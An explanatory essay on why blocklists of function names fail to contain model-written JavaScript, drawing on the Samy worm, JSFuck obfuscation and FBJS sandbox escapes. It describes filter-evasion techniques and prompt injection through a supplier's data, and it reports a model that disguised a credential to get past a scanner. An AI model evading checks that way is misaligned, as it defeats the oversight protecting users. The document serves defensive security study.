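# Why blocklists of dangerous function names fail as defences for model-generated code

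## What a name filter checks and how a program reaches a function

Many applications now ask a language model for a short program and run it immediately, with little or no human review. This code can do damage, so developers often check it before it runs. The simplest check is a name filter, which rejects the code if it contains any name on a blocklist, a list of forbidden functions and properties. The filter allows any name that isn't on the list, unlike an allowlist, which rejects every name it doesn't include.

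Website operators faced this problem before language models existed, because they have long run advertisements, maps and code libraries from other companies inside pages that also hold private data. *JavaScript Sandboxing*, Van Acker and Sabelfeld's 2016 survey of research on confining such scripts, cites a 2012 count in which 88.45% of the 10,000 most popular sites loaded JavaScript from a third party. Much of what engineers know about name filters comes from confining these scripts, and it applies to generated code almost unchanged.

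Suppose a wholesaler's staff use a web page that shows the company's private purchase prices. Scripts on the page can also read its login cookie, a short text that identifies the signed-in user to the server. An employee asks for a bar chart of prices by month. The application sends the request and some of the data to a language model, which returns a chart widget in JavaScript. Before running the widget (the guest), the page (the host) searches the widget's code for four names: `fetch` and `XMLHttpRequest`, which send requests over the network; `eval`, which runs text as code; and `document.cookie`, which holds the page's cookies. If any of them appears, the host does not run the widget.

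Browsers separate websites by origin, the combination of scheme (such as https), host name and port number. A script from one origin cannot read another origin's data without permission. But all JavaScript that runs within an origin, trusted or not, has access to everything the origin has, as Van Acker and Sabelfeld stress. A widget that should only draw bars can therefore read the cookie and send requests to the server as the signed-in user. The widget does not need the cookie, so the host would like to keep it out of the widget's reach altogether. It does need the prices to draw the chart, so the host can only try to stop them from leaving the page.

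### Names, properties and the global object

A JavaScript object is a collection of named slots called properties. *Property accessors*, a page in MDN's reference for web developers, describes two ways to reach a property. In the first, the programmer writes the name after a dot, as in `document.createElement`. In the second, called computed access, the programmer writes an expression in square brackets and the browser uses its value as the name, so `document["createElement"]` reaches the same property. The expression can be a fixed string, a variable or a function call.

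These slots hold functions the same way they hold any other value. A method is a property that holds a reference to a function, and a program can copy that reference into a variable, store it in another object or pass it on.

Built-in functions such as `fetch` are also properties, in their case of the global object. Every JavaScript environment has one global object, and a program can use its properties without naming it. In a browser page the global object is `window`, so `fetch(...)` and `window.fetch(...)` call the same function. MDN's *Window* documents `fetch` as a method of `window`, and its examples call it both ways. MDN's *Global object* lists `self`, `frames` and `globalThis` as other names for the global object, and adds that the object always holds a reference to itself, so `window.window.fetch` also refers to the same function.

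A name is one way for a program to reach a function. Banning the name leaves the function and the other ways of reaching it in place. Three short programs show this, each making the browser send the same request to the same address.

```js
// 1. A direct call
fetch("https://example.com/");

// 2. A call through another variable
const get = fetch;
get("https://example.com/");

// 3. A computed access, with the name joined from two strings
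window["fe" + "tch"]("https://example.com/");
```

A text search for `fetch` catches programs 1 and 2. It misses program 3, which assembles the name only when it runs, so the five letters never appear together in its text. A search for `fetch(`, with the bracket, catches only program 1. Developers still have a reason to prefer this narrower search, because the broader one also rejects a harmless chart titled "Prices fetched at noon", just as a search for `eval` rejects a variable called `retrievalDate`.

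The entry `document.cookie` is even weaker because it matches only when the two names appear together. If the widget stores `document` in a variable `d` and then reads `d.cookie`, both names appear in the code but the phrase `document.cookie` does not.

These techniques require no cunning. Programmers often give functions shorter names, and chart code uses computed access heavily. For example, `prices[month]` has the same form as program 3, but with a harmless object and a harmless name. A host that rejected all square brackets around expressions would reject most of the charts it is meant to show.

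The list's second weakness is that it is incomplete. Browsers offer more ways to communicate than the two on this host's list; Van Acker and Sabelfeld mention WebSockets and the real-time channels used for calls, among others. Browsers also gain new functions. An interface definition in the source code of Chromium, the open-source project Google Chrome is built on, gives `window` a method called `fetchLater` in addition to the older `fetch`. A filter that searches for the letters `fetch` happens to catch `fetchLater`, but one that compares whole names misses it until someone adds it to the list.

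### Text, syntax tree and running program

A filter that works on raw text treats the program as a string of characters, so it cannot distinguish a function call from a word in a comment or a chart title. As the examples above show, it blocks some harmless programs and allows some dangerous ones.

At the next level, the host first runs a parser, which turns the text into a syntax tree that records which parts are calls, variables and strings. Spacing and comments no longer affect the check, and the host can also determine which variable a name refers to. ESLint, a widely used tool for finding mistakes in JavaScript code, has a rule of this kind called *no-restricted-globals*. It reports any use of a global variable that the developer has listed, unless the program has declared its own variable with the same name. By default, it does not report a listed global that the program reaches through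 the global object, as in `window.Promise`. An option adds this check for `window`, `self` and `globalThis`, but the developer has to add any other name for the object by hand. This is reasonable for a tool meant to help cooperative programmers, but a defence that borrows such a rule also borrows the assumption that the programmer is cooperative.

The tree for program 3 contains an access to `window` whose property name is the sum of two strings. A more careful checker could add the strings itself and find `fetch`. But the parts of the name can also come from a table of data, a server's reply or something the user types, and then the checker may not be able to work out the name before the program runs. Van Acker and Sabelfeld give an extreme case with `eval`. Their program asks the user for a line of text, computes its MD5 hash (a fingerprint that is hard to turn back into the text) and runs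 the line as code only if the hash equals a stored value. Even a checker that reads the whole program has no practical way to find out what it will execute. A name filter would reject this program because the word `eval` appears in it, which is a good reason to have `eval` on the list, but listing `eval` does not help with property names that are known only when the program runs.

Is this only a matter of cleverer checkers? In part it is not. In 2006 Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, worked out which security rules each kind of mechanism can enforce. They describe a run of a program as a sequence of events. Let *B* be a set of prohibited events, for instance "the program sends a network request". A program *M* satisfies the rule if

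> for every possible run χ of *M*, and every event *e* in χ, *e* is not in *B*.

To enforce this rule exactly, a check made before the program runs must always finish, accept every program that satisfies the rule and reject every program that breaks it. No check can do this for programs in general. For any program *Q* that sends no requests itself, we can build a new program that runs *Q* and then sends one. The new program breaks the rule exactly when *Q* finishes. A perfect check would therefore decide whether every such *Q* finishes. This is the halting problem, and Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure solves it.

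This result rules out a perfect check, but not a safe one that errs towards rejection. Hamlen and colleagues call such a check a conservative approximation. It rejects every bad program and some good ones too. Researchers later proved properties of JavaScript subsets built on that principle, which strictly limit computed access. A name blocklist errs towards acceptance, because it accepts anything it does not recognise.

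A monitor that checks a program as it runs avoids the problem of names assembled at run time. It doesn't have to predict what the program will do, because it blocks a prohibited action just before it happens. By then "fe" and "tch" have been joined into `fetch`, and all three programs are doing the same thing. Browsers have a check of this kind. A site can send a Content Security Policy, a set of restrictions for its own pages, whose `connect-src` directive controls where `fetch` may connect. The browser applies the directive to the request, regardless of how the program obtained the function.

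Run-time checks slow programs down, and a monitor may have to stop a program partway through, whereas a check before the run stops it before it has done anything. A monitor also has to be placed where it can observe the event. Browsers have a natural place for one because, as Van Acker and Sabelfeld point out, the JavaScript engine can only compute on its own and has to go through other parts of the browser to reach the network or the screen.

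Rewriting combines the levels. The host inserts checks into the code before the run, and they act during it, so the host need not reject code that it cannot judge. In program 3, a rewriter would leave the addition unchanged and pass its result to a function that inspects the finished name. The check works only if the guest cannot interfere with that function, which shares the guest's language and often its objects.

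### Where harmful generated code comes from

How much these gaps matter depends on where the threat comes from. In *Schneier on Security*, Schneier advises builders to identify the threats before designing the defence, because otherwise they risk defending against the wrong adversary. For the chart widget, a threat could come from four sources.

The most innocent cause is a mistake. Hugging Face's *smolagents documentation*, for a library that runs model-written code, warns that a model may produce a harmful command by accident while trying to be helpful, but rates the risk as low. In the example, the model might add a call to `fetch` that loads fresh prices from a public address, because much of the chart code it learned from does so.

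The user may also be malicious. If only that user sees the page, they gain little from an attack, because they already have access to their own cookies. The risk is greater when the application saves the chart and shows it to colleagues, because the code then runs in their browsers with their cookies. It is also greater when the generated code runs on a server that many people share. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* starts from this arrangement, with a model that writes Python to draw a bar chart.

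In prompt injection, the user is honest but the data contains an attacker's instructions. Suppose a supplier's product description in the price table includes a sentence telling the model what to put in the widget. The model reads the table to label the axes and may follow that sentence. If it does, the supplier influences code that runs inside the page without having access to the page itself. Years earlier, web security researchers used the term "gadget attacker" for someone in nearly this position, who cannot intercept any traffic but can get a site to include a component of the attacker's choosing. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* concludes that developers should treat all model-written code as untrusted, because the model takes instructions from untrusted input.

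Finally, a model may pursue its assigned task by means that nobody intended. The evidence is thin but direct. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model in internal use, after a scanner had blocked one of its attempts, disguised the credential the scanner was looking for and wrote in its reasoning that it did so to get around the scanner. This is the company's own account, and the scanner did not check function names.

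Mistakes differ from the rest because they do not change in response to the filter. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham asked why people kept finding errors in cryptographic protocols only a few messages long, years after publication, and blamed an opponent who can alter messages at will. Schneier's 2001 foreword to *Security Engineering* contrasted "Satan's computer" with "Murphy's computer", on which things go wrong at random. A name filter works fairly well against random mistakes, because an accidental call to `fetch` has no reason to take an unusual form and will nearly always look like program 1. But a person who wants the request to go out will try program 1, see it fail and write program 3.

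Generated code can get past a name filter without anyone intending harm. Many applications return the error message to the model and ask for another version. Each round keeps rejected code out of the page but lets through any version the filter misses, so a model asked only to draw a chart may end up producing code that still sends the blocked request, with the function name written differently.

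### Catching and containing

Defenders and critics of name filters often talk past each other because "the filter works" can mean two things. It can mean that the filter catches bad code, rejecting some, perhaps most, of the harmful programs it receives. This is a claim about a sample, and a test on a few hundred widgets can support it. "The filter works" can also mean that the filter contains bad code, so that no program it accepts can do the forbidden thing. This claim covers every program that anyone could write, so a single counterexample refutes it. Program 3 is a counterexample for the host's four-name list.

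A high score on the first claim is weak evidence for the second. Suppose a filter rejects 99 of every 100 harmful programs in a test collection. If each of an attacker's attempts independently had the same 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeded would be about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). This calculation is optimistic, because an attacker who can guess what is on the list does not draw programs at random from the test collection, and program 3 gets past the text search every time.

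NVIDIA likewise says that filtering generated code for known bad patterns reduces opportunistic attacks but cannot stop a determined adversary. Its companion article on charts gives a Python example in which a pattern that excludes calls to the `os` module, which can start other programs, may overlook `subprocess`, which can also start them. Adding `subprocess` to the list blocks more dangerous calls but does not contain the code, because, as the article also points out, code can often reach the same functions through the internals of a library the filter allows.

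Containment alone is easy, since a host can contain every widget by rejecting them all. The wholesaler needs a method that lets ordinary charts through and still contains the worst widget anyone could submit. A filter that catches some harmful widgets but can't contain them all is still useful alongside such a method, because it can give early warnings and guard against slips, provided that nobody relies on it to protect the cookie.

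## Matching banned words in the text of scripts, from 2005

MySpace, the most popular social network of 2005, ran a search much like the wholesaler's. The site let members decorate their profile pages with HTML, the markup language of web pages, but tried to keep out scripts, because a script on a profile runs in every visitor's browser under that visitor's login. Its servers deleted certain tags and words from each submission and published the rest.

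On 4 October 2005 a 19-year-old member who called himself Samy got a script past this filter. His *Technical explanation of The MySpace Worm*, which he released after MySpace closed the hole, describes the filter's rules in the order he ran into them.

### The Samy worm

As far as Samy could tell, the filter allowed only a few tags, including links, images and `div` blocks. It removed `script` tags and attributes such as `onClick`, which hold code. But it allowed style rules, which normally set a page's colours and backgrounds, and Internet Explorer and some versions of Safari also ran JavaScript inside them. Samy could put his code there, but the site still deleted banned words wherever they appeared.

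One of them was `javascript`, which he needed to mark the contents of the style rule as code. He put a line break between `java` and `script`. The filter no longer found the word, and the browsers ignored the break. Another was `innerHTML`, the property that holds a page's markup, from which his script had to read the visitor's member number. He wrote the name in two halves and had `eval` run the joined text:

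```js
eval('document.body.inne' + 'rHTML')
```

He split `onreadystatechange`, the property scripts of that period used to receive a server's reply, in the same way. The site also deleted any quotation mark after a backslash, so he generated quotation marks from their character codes.

Samy also ran into the limits of text search. His script searched the page for the word `friendID` to find the member number, but it could match its own code first because the code contained the same word, so he split that word as well.

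MySpace also had a defence that did not depend on matching words. Before adding a friend, it showed a confirmation page containing a random code and required that code back. The script requested the page, read the code and returned it. It could do this because it ran inside the site with the visitor's cookies, so it had the visitor's full authority there.

The script made each visitor add Samy as a friend, wrote "but most of all, samy is my hero" on the visitor's profile and copied itself there, which made it a worm. Computerworld New Zealand's *Teen uses worm to boost popularity* reports that after thirteen hours Samy had about 2,500 new friends and 6,400 further requests. Grossman's *Cross-Site Scripting Worms & Viruses* (2007) says the worm altered over a million profiles on a site with 32 million users, and that MySpace had to shut down to stop it. By his count, the Code Red worm of 2001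 infected 359,000 computers in its first day. Grossman's company sold website security and had a reason to stress the danger, but *Spectator*, a research paper on detecting such worms, similarly reports close to a million added friends.

The worm's code contains `eval` and `XMLHttpRequest` in full, so the wholesaler's search would have rejected it, but that may not have helped much. Lavoie (2006), in *Myspace.com*, reported that by April 2006 MySpace was deleting the word `eval` too, but that the site had another hole.

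This one began in one of MySpace's own scripts, which showed whether members were online. The script read a text label from certain elements of the page, pasted it unchecked into a JavaScript statement and ran the statement with `eval`, so a member could put code in the label. The filter deleted `eval` from the member's text but allowed `setTimeout`, a timer function that also runs text as code, so Lavoie used that instead. He wrote the rest of his program as a list of character codes, in which no banned word could appear.

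MySpace responded by banning another word, `UserDataNode`, which its script used to find the labels. The filter replaced the word with two dots, but MySpace left the faulty script as it was, and Lavoie argued that it should have repaired the script instead. He was annoyed with the company, which had mostly ignored him, but he had a point, because the new ban relied on a filter that people kept getting around. The wholesaler's page would have the same hole if one of its own scripts passed a chart's title to `eval`, however carefully the host had searched the widget.

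MySpace also deleted banned words, whereas the wholesaler rejects any program that contains one. Deleting is worse because a filter that makes a single pass can create the word it is meant to remove. For example, removing `eval` from the middle of `evevalal` leaves `eval`.

### Obfuscation, sorted by what it defeats

Samy's tricks are examples of obfuscation, which changes how code looks without changing what it does. Cisco Talos' *JavaScript obfuscation from party trick to phishing kit*, a guide by a malware analyst, collects the common techniques. It describes some as benign, such as minification, which shortens names and removes spaces to make files smaller. It helps someone building a filter to know how closely a checker must examine obfuscated code to recognise what it hides.

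| Disguise | Example | Search of the raw text | Check of the syntax tree | Monitor at the browser call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces and comments | `document /* x */ .cookie` | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Character escapes | `f\u0065tch(url)` | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Split strings | `document["coo" + "kie"]` | Misses it | Finds it if the checker joins the strings | Finds it |
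| Encoded payload | A long string that the program decodes and runs | Misses it | Usually misses it | Finds it when the payload acts |

Comments and escapes defeat only filters that search the raw text of a script. JavaScript lets a programmer write any letter in a name as its Unicode number, so `\u0065` stands for `e`. The parser converts the number back to the letter before it builds the syntax tree, so a checker that works on the tree finds the ordinary name.

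A checker can recover a banned name split across two fixed strings by joining them. But obfuscation tools can move all of a program's strings into one list, shuffle or encode the list, and make the program fetch each string through a small decoder function. To recover the names, the checker then has to run or imitate part of the program to work out what the decoder returns.

With an encoded payload, the syntax tree shows one long string and a few lines that decode it. The harmful program has no tree of its own until `eval`, `setTimeout` or `Function` (a built-in function that makes a new function out of text) turns the decoded text into code. Talos recommends that analysts use this step to expose the program by replacing `eval` with a function that prints its input, running the sample on an isolated machine and repeating the process for the next layer. This works well for understanding one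 sample, but a host that did it automatically would have to run the program before deciding whether to allow it, and the program may behave differently under observation. Talos describes samples that look for signs of an analysis tool, refuse to run outside an expected website or wait until a quick scan is over.

### JavaScript without letters

A defender could also ban the functions used to assemble banned words, such as `fromCharCode` and functions that decode text. But the list would have to extend to punctuation, because the educational programming style *JSFuck*, by aemkei, can express any JavaScript program using only six characters: square brackets, round brackets, the exclamation mark and the plus sign.

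The method relies on the way JavaScript automatically converts values from one type to another. The exclamation mark means "not" and turns a value into true or false. The plus sign adds numbers or joins text, converting the values on either side as needed.

```js
[]                 // an empty list
![]                // "not" a list: the value false
![] + []           // the text "false"
+[]                // the number 0
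(![] + [])[+[]]    // character 0 of "false": the letter f
```

A programmer can produce the words "true" and "undefined" in similar ways to get more letters. The programmer can then spell `find`, the name of a method that every list has, and reach the method by computed access. Converting the method to text gives the beginning of its definition, which includes the words "function" and "native code" and so supplies more letters.

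The programmer soon has enough letters to spell `constructor`. Any value's `constructor` property gives the function that makes values of its kind. For a function, that is `Function`, which lets the programmer run any text as code. The programmer can get the missing lowercase letters by writing numbers in base 36, whose digits run from 0 to 9 and then from a to z. Running `return this` through `Function` returns the global object, which gives access to `fetch` and `document`.

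In aemkei's example, a call that takes eight characters in ordinary JavaScript becomes more than a thousand characters long. The technique still works for large programs. *JScrewIt*, an encoder that grew out of JSFuck, offers a working copy of jQuery, a widely used code library, written using only the same six characters.

A host could easily recognise and reject such a program, so JSFuck matters little as an attack, but it proves that a program can reach any function without containing a single letter of its name. Banning the punctuation would not work, because chart code needs brackets and plus signs, and aemkei's documentation also lists substitutes for some of the six characters. It is better to block the step that turns text into code. A site's Content Security Policy can make the browser refuse `eval` and `Function`, whatever the program looks like.

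### Patterns that allow for inserted characters

The obvious way to catch `javascript` when a line break splits the word is to use a pattern that allows for the break. NoScript, a browser extension that lets users decide which sites may run scripts, uses such a pattern in its injection checker. The checker examines data being sent to a website, such as the contents of a web address, for text that could run as a script there. Debian, an operating system that includes the extension, publishes the source code of version 10.1.9.6.

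A short function called `fuzzify` inserts a pattern before every letter of a banned name. The pattern matches any run of spaces or punctuation, and optionally the start of a comment followed by anything, so the entry `eval` also matches `e v a l` and `e/* some text */val`. JavaScript doesn't allow gaps inside a name, so the pattern is presumably meant for websites that delete some characters from the data they receive, which would join the letters again.

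The banned names include `eval`, `fetch`, `document`, `import` and `write`, several of which are ordinary English words. Matching the name alone would flag many harmless addresses, so the checker also looks for suspicious punctuation around it, such as an opening bracket, and tests whether the text could be valid JavaScript. For events such as `onclick`, which can trigger code, the developers generate the list automatically from the source code of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. This is a sensible way to fill gaps in hand-written lists, as long as someone reruns the generator when the browser changes.

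Even with these precautions, the developers had to keep making exceptions. According to a comment in the code, dots in web addresses can cause false alarms, so the checker removes many of them before it looks further. The developers also added special rules for the login system OpenID and the webmail service GMX, both with references to discussions on a support forum. Another rule exempts round brackets in the titles of wiki pages. Each exception prevents a broken page for some users, but it also excludes some text from inspection, and an attacker can find these gaps by reading the source code.

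NoScript also has an easier task than the wholesaler. A web address rarely has any reason to contain JavaScript, so anything that looks like code is suspect, whereas the chart widget consists entirely of code. NoScript's checker treats text between backticks as a warning sign, along with the arrow `=>` that defines a short function. Programmers use both all the time, so a host that borrowed these patterns would reject most of its charts.

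*Unbundle-Rewrite-Rebundle* (Ali, Snyder and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that removes tracking libraries from websites' code without relying on names. Developers now routinely use tools that merge many files into one and shorten the names, which makes text patterns unreliable even when nobody is hiding anything. The system strips all names from the syntax tree, computes a fingerprint of its shape and compares this with the fingerprints of known trackers. In a test with three tracking libraries on popular sites, every match was correct and the system found 95% of the copies, taking an average of 0.43 seconds per script. The method works because thousands of sites use copies of the same library. But a language model writes each widget afresh, so the host has no earlier copy to compare it with.

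### How common hidden calls are

A simpler rule would be to reject any program whose browser calls the host cannot identify. *Hiding in Plain Site* (Sarker, Jueckstock and Kapravelos, 2020) can be used to estimate how much that rule would reject on the open web. The researchers visited the 100,000 most popular sites with a modified version of Chromium that recorded every browser function and property the scripts used. A second program then searched the scripts' source code for each recorded use, and the researchers counted any use it could not account for as concealed.

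The researchers found at least one script making a concealed call on 95.90% of the domains they managed to visit. They also found that `eval` was no longer the main means of hiding calls, which makes filters that concentrate on it less effective. Because a single advertiser's script is enough for a domain to be counted, the percentage doesn't show what share of all scripts hide anything.

Other counts are far lower. *FV8* (2024), a paper about a tool for exposing evasive scripts, cites research in which 25% of malicious JavaScript was obfuscated, against 0.5% for the 20,000 most popular sites. Dark Reading's *JavaScript Packing Found in More Than 25% of Malicious Sites* (2021) covers similar work at the internet company Akamai. That work looked for traces of packers, which wrap a program in an encoded payload. The gap between 0.5% and 95.90% probably comes largely from different definitions.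 A search for packers finds deliberately wrapped scripts, while Sarker and colleagues counted any call their analysis could not trace.

Neither definition gives a good rule for rejecting code on the web. Suppose one script in a thousand is malicious, and take the 25% and 0.5% as rough shares of scripts. A host that rejected all obfuscated scripts would miss three quarters of the malicious ones, and only about 5% of the scripts it rejected would be malicious. Rejecting every script with an untraceable call would catch more malicious ones but would affect nearly every site that Sarker and colleagues visited.

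The second rule is more practical for generated code. Code that draws a chart doesn't need to be packed, and the host can require plain code in the prompt. The web figures come from scripts that people minified, bundled and sometimes disguised before publishing, so they probably overstate what the wholesaler would lose.

*The WASM Cloak* (2025) compares detectors that read source code with defences that intercept calls to the browser. It tests them on browser fingerprinting, in which a site recognises visitors by small differences between their devices and browsers. The researchers disguised fingerprinting scripts with WebAssembly, a compact binary format that browsers run alongside JavaScript. The detectors became less reliable, while the defences that intercept calls kept working.

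### Could a cleverer analysis settle the matter?

No checker can always determine whether a program will call `fetch`, even though analysis tools keep improving and language models can already decode small pieces of obfuscated code. The halting problem rules this out, just as it ruled out a perfect check for prohibited events in general. If we added a call to `fetch` at the end of a program that sends no requests, we could tell from the checker's verdict on the longer program whether the original one finishes.

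For any checker that always answers yes or no, a second construction produces a program that the checker gets wrong. The program contains a copy of the checker. It obtains its own text, much as the Samy worm did to spread, and runs the checker on it. If the answer is "will call `fetch`", the program stops, and if the answer is "will not", it calls `fetch`, so the checker is wrong in both cases.

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. If we count a program's requests as part of its output, calling `fetch` is a property of this kind, because some programs call it and others do not. A name filter instead checks whether the program's text contains the letters `fetch`, which any computer can do almost instantly.

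Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, so a program must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state. A checker could in principle follow the program until one of these happened, but even a kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, which is too many for any checker to get through.

Every checker will refuse some programs that would never call `fetch`, accept some that would, or fail to give a verdict on some. Without a verdict, the host still has to decide whether to run the program. Practical checkers limit their own work (NoScript's code declares a maximum of 1,200 loops for one of its tests), and somebody has to decide what happens when a checker reaches its limit.

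The theorem would hold even if a checker misjudged only one program in a billion. It also doesn't imply that a particular widget is hard to judge, and most charts are probably easy. People who cite the halting problem to dismiss every check made before a program runs overstate the theorem.

They also overlook the conservative check, which rejects some harmless programs. A Java compiler, for example, rejects a program that assigns text to an integer variable, even in a branch that can never run. Few programmers mind, because they can easily write the program another way. If the host permits only a restricted language in which no program can reach `fetch`, the answer to whether a program can reach it is always no, so the halting problem is not an obstacle. However, the host can't run useful programs that the restricted language cannot express.

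Refusing a harmless widget matters less when a model wrote it, because little work is lost and the model can produce another version in seconds. These retries are dangerous with a blocklist, but a host can allow any number of them if its check never accepts a harmful program. It is hard to design a language that is restricted enough for such a check and can still draw charts. From 2007, several groups tried to define one as a subset of JavaScript.

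## Banning property names in parsed JavaScript, 2007 to 2010

One of these groups was at Facebook, which opened its site to outside developers in 2007 and had them write applications in FBML, a variant of HTML. Developers built millions of these applications, according to Facebook's *Moving to a Modern Platform*. Any scripts in them had to be in FBJS, a restricted form of JavaScript.

Many Facebook applications became part of a user's profile and had to interact with the rest of it, so Facebook did not put every application in an iframe, a page within a page that the browser can treat as a separate origin. Instead, Facebook's servers fetched the developer's code, checked and rewrote it, and inserted it into Facebook's own page. An application that escaped the restrictions could read the page's cookie and act as the signed-in user, on a site that reported 200 million active users in 2009.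 The wholesaler's page has the same arrangement, except that a language model writes the code instead of outside developers.

### How FBJS rewrote a program

FBJS had the same syntax as JavaScript, so developers could write more or less as usual. Facebook's servers then parsed each script and made four main changes, which Maffeis and Taly describe in *Language-Based Isolation of Untrusted JavaScript*. The changes are shown here with the function names that Facebook used in 2009.

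| The developer wrote | The browser received | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `document.domain` | `a12345_document.domain` | Points the script to a substitute for `document` |
| `this` | `$FBJS.ref(this)` | Gives `null` if `this` is the global object |
| `o.constructor` | An access to a useless property of `o` | Blocks a listed name |
| `o[e]` | `a12345_o[$FBJS.idx(e)]` | Checks a computed name when the program runs |

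The prefix `a12345_` was different for each application. It worked much like an allowlist, because a script that mentioned `document` got `a12345_document`, an object from Facebook's library that stood between the script and the real one. A prefixed name referred to nothing if Facebook had not supplied an object for it. Facebook therefore didn't have to think of every dangerous global function in advance.

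It could not rename properties in the same way, because `prices.length` has to keep its meaning. Instead, it used a blocklist of property names, which included `parent` and `constructor` because both can lead to the global object.

The word `this` needed its own rule. In a call such as `chart.draw()`, `this` refers to `chart` while `draw` runs. But if a program copied `draw` into a variable and called it alone, the JavaScript of that time set `this` to the global object. A script could then write `this.document` to reach the real `document` without using the prefixed name. Facebook's `ref` function returned `null` if `this` was the global object.

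The last row of the table covers names that a program assembles as it runs. In `window["fe" + "tch"]`, the browser joins the two strings and passes the result to `idx`, which checks it against the blocklist. Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly note in *Run-Time Enforcement of Secure JavaScript Subsets* that ordinary obfuscation doesn't defeat this check. It would have caught Samy's split words, which got past MySpace.

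### How a script could switch off the checks

The checks ran in the same language as the guest code and used the same kinds of objects. In late 2008 Maffeis and Taly tried to prove that FBJS prevented applications from reaching the global object, but found ways for them to do so.

Two of the problems were methods in Facebook's library that returned their own `this`, one for sending messages and one for encoding text. A script could copy either method into a variable, call it without an object, and get back the global object. Facebook had rewritten `this` in the developers' code but not in its own library.

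Another flaw let a script replace the `ref` function. Under the JavaScript standard, local variables are properties of scope objects. The browser looks up a variable in the innermost scope object first and works outwards to the global object. Scripts are not supposed to access scope objects, but the standard allowed it in an odd case. If a script threw a function as an error and caught it, the browser stored the function in a new scope object under a name the script chose. When the script called the function by that name, the browser treated it as a method of the scope object and set `this` to that object.

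Facebook's `ref` function let the scope object through because it was not the global object. The script could then give the scope object a property called `ref`, set to a function that returned its argument. Inside that scope, the name `ref` now resolved to the script's function instead of Facebook's, so `ref(this)` returned the global object.

Maffeis and Taly also found a version that used a function calling itself. Both attacks worked in Safari because it followed the standard in both cases. Opera and Chrome were vulnerable only to the first attack, and Firefox only to the second. Neither worked in Internet Explorer 7, because it departed from the standard both times. But the two library methods exposed the global object in every browser.

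Facebook fixed these flaws within 24 hours of hearing about them. It moved the checks into an object called `$FBJS`, a name that scripts could not use. This stopped the published attacks, but nobody yet had a complete list of the ways a script could reach a forbidden property.

### What a ban on property names has to cover

In 2009, Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly drew up such a list in *Isolating JavaScript with Filters, Rewriting, and Wrappers*. They worked from about 60 pages of rules they had already written for each step of a JavaScript program, based on the 1999 third edition of the language's standard.

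Their problem starts with a page that runs several untrusted programs and has a blocklist *B* of property names. The host may reject some programs, rewrite the others and prepare the page before any of them run. Let *H* be the browser's memory after this preparation, *Enf(P)* the rewritten form of a program *P*, and *Access* the set of property names that a program reads or writes while it runs. The host has to find a useful subset of JavaScript in which

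> Access(*H*, *Enf(P)*) ∩ *B* = ∅ for every program *P* in the subset.

The first goal, containment, is that no program the host accepts ever reads or writes a property whose name is on the list. The second is to keep the untrusted programs apart, so that no two of them share any global variables except certain built-in ones.

The researchers found only three kinds of expression that access a property by naming it:

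- `x`, a plain name. The browser looks for it in the scope objects, and since the global object is the last of them, a plain name can reach any global property.
- `e.x`, a name after a dot.
- `e1[e2]`, computed access.

The browser evaluates `e1[e2]` in several steps. It works out `e1`, then `e2`. It then converts the first value to an object and the second to text, if they aren't already, before accessing the property. Any of these steps can fail or have side effects, and a conversion can run code that the guest has written.

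JavaScript also accesses some properties that the program does not name. If a program joins text to an object, as in `"Total: " + o`, the browser calls the object's `toString` method to convert it to text. No algorithm can always determine which names a program will use this way, but they all come from a fixed set. It contains the numbers that index lists, along with `toString`, `valueOf`, `length`, `prototype`, `constructor`, `message`, `arguments`, `Object`, `Array` and `RegExp`.

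The published set also includes `toNumber` by mistake. Hopwood (2009), in *[Caja] Language-Based Isolation of Untrusted JavaScript*, asked on a JavaScript design mailing list where the name came from, since the standard doesn't mention it. Brendan Eich, who created JavaScript, replied that it was an error and that he had already told the researchers. They repeated it in the later paper. It does no harm there, because an extra name only makes the theorem apply to slightly fewer blocklists. Leaving out a real name could have made the theorem false.

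A ban on names is useless if a guest can write new code that the filter never sees. In the 1999 version of JavaScript, only `eval` and `Function` turn text into code. A program can reach `Function` by name or through the `constructor` property, as JSFuck does. Browsers add others, such as `setTimeout`, which Lavoie used on MySpace, and the host has to handle those separately.

Finally, a guest must not obtain the global object. Apart from `this`, the researchers found four built-in methods that can return it: `valueOf`, which every object has, and the list methods `concat`, `sort` and `reverse`. They cause the same problem as Facebook's two library methods. For example, `sort` normally returns the list it has sorted, but it could return the global object if a program called it without a list.

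### Filters, rewrites and wrappers

After listing the routes, the researchers could close them one at a time. Their filter rejects any program that contains `eval`, `Function`, `constructor`, any name from *B*, or any name beginning with a dollar sign. The host reserves the dollar-sign names for its own checks.

The filter checks single names in the parsed program, so it catches both `document.cookie` and `d.cookie`, while the wholesaler's search misses `d.cookie`. The filter also rejects more programs that are harmless. If the wholesaler sells biscuits and the widget reads `sales.cookie`, the filter rejects the widget, although `sales` has nothing to do with the browser's cookies.

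The filter could have rejected all computed access too. Maffeis and Taly had worked out such a subset earlier, and it needs no checks at run time. But a programmer who wants item `n` of a list `a` then has to write `a.slice(n, n+1).pop()` instead of `a[n]`, and a table with named columns is harder still. In the later paper Maffeis and colleagues call a subset based on filtering alone far too restrictive to replace FBJS. They rewrite computed access instead:

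```js
// The guest's code
prices[month]

// The rewritten code, shortened
a12345_prices[($ = a12345_month, {
  toString: function () {
    $ = $String($);
    return $BL[$] ? "bad" : $;
  }
})]
```

The rewritten code saves the value of `month` in the variable `$` and puts a new object between the brackets. Since a property name has to be text, the browser calls the new object's `toString` method. That method converts the saved value to text with `$String`, the host's copy of the built-in conversion function, and looks up the result in the blocklist, `$BL`. If the name is on the list, the method returns "bad", and the program gets the property `bad`, which normally doesn't exist. Otherwise it returns the text it has just checked. The full version also checks for `eval`, `Function`, `constructor` and names that begin with a dollar sign.

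A program that computes a forbidden name therefore keeps running. In the biscuit example, `sales[product]` would silently give no value when `product` was "cookie", and the chart would lack a bar. The researchers mention that the host could raise an error instead, though they think this fits JavaScript's conventions less well. An error would be better for a chart of prices, because someone would notice it.

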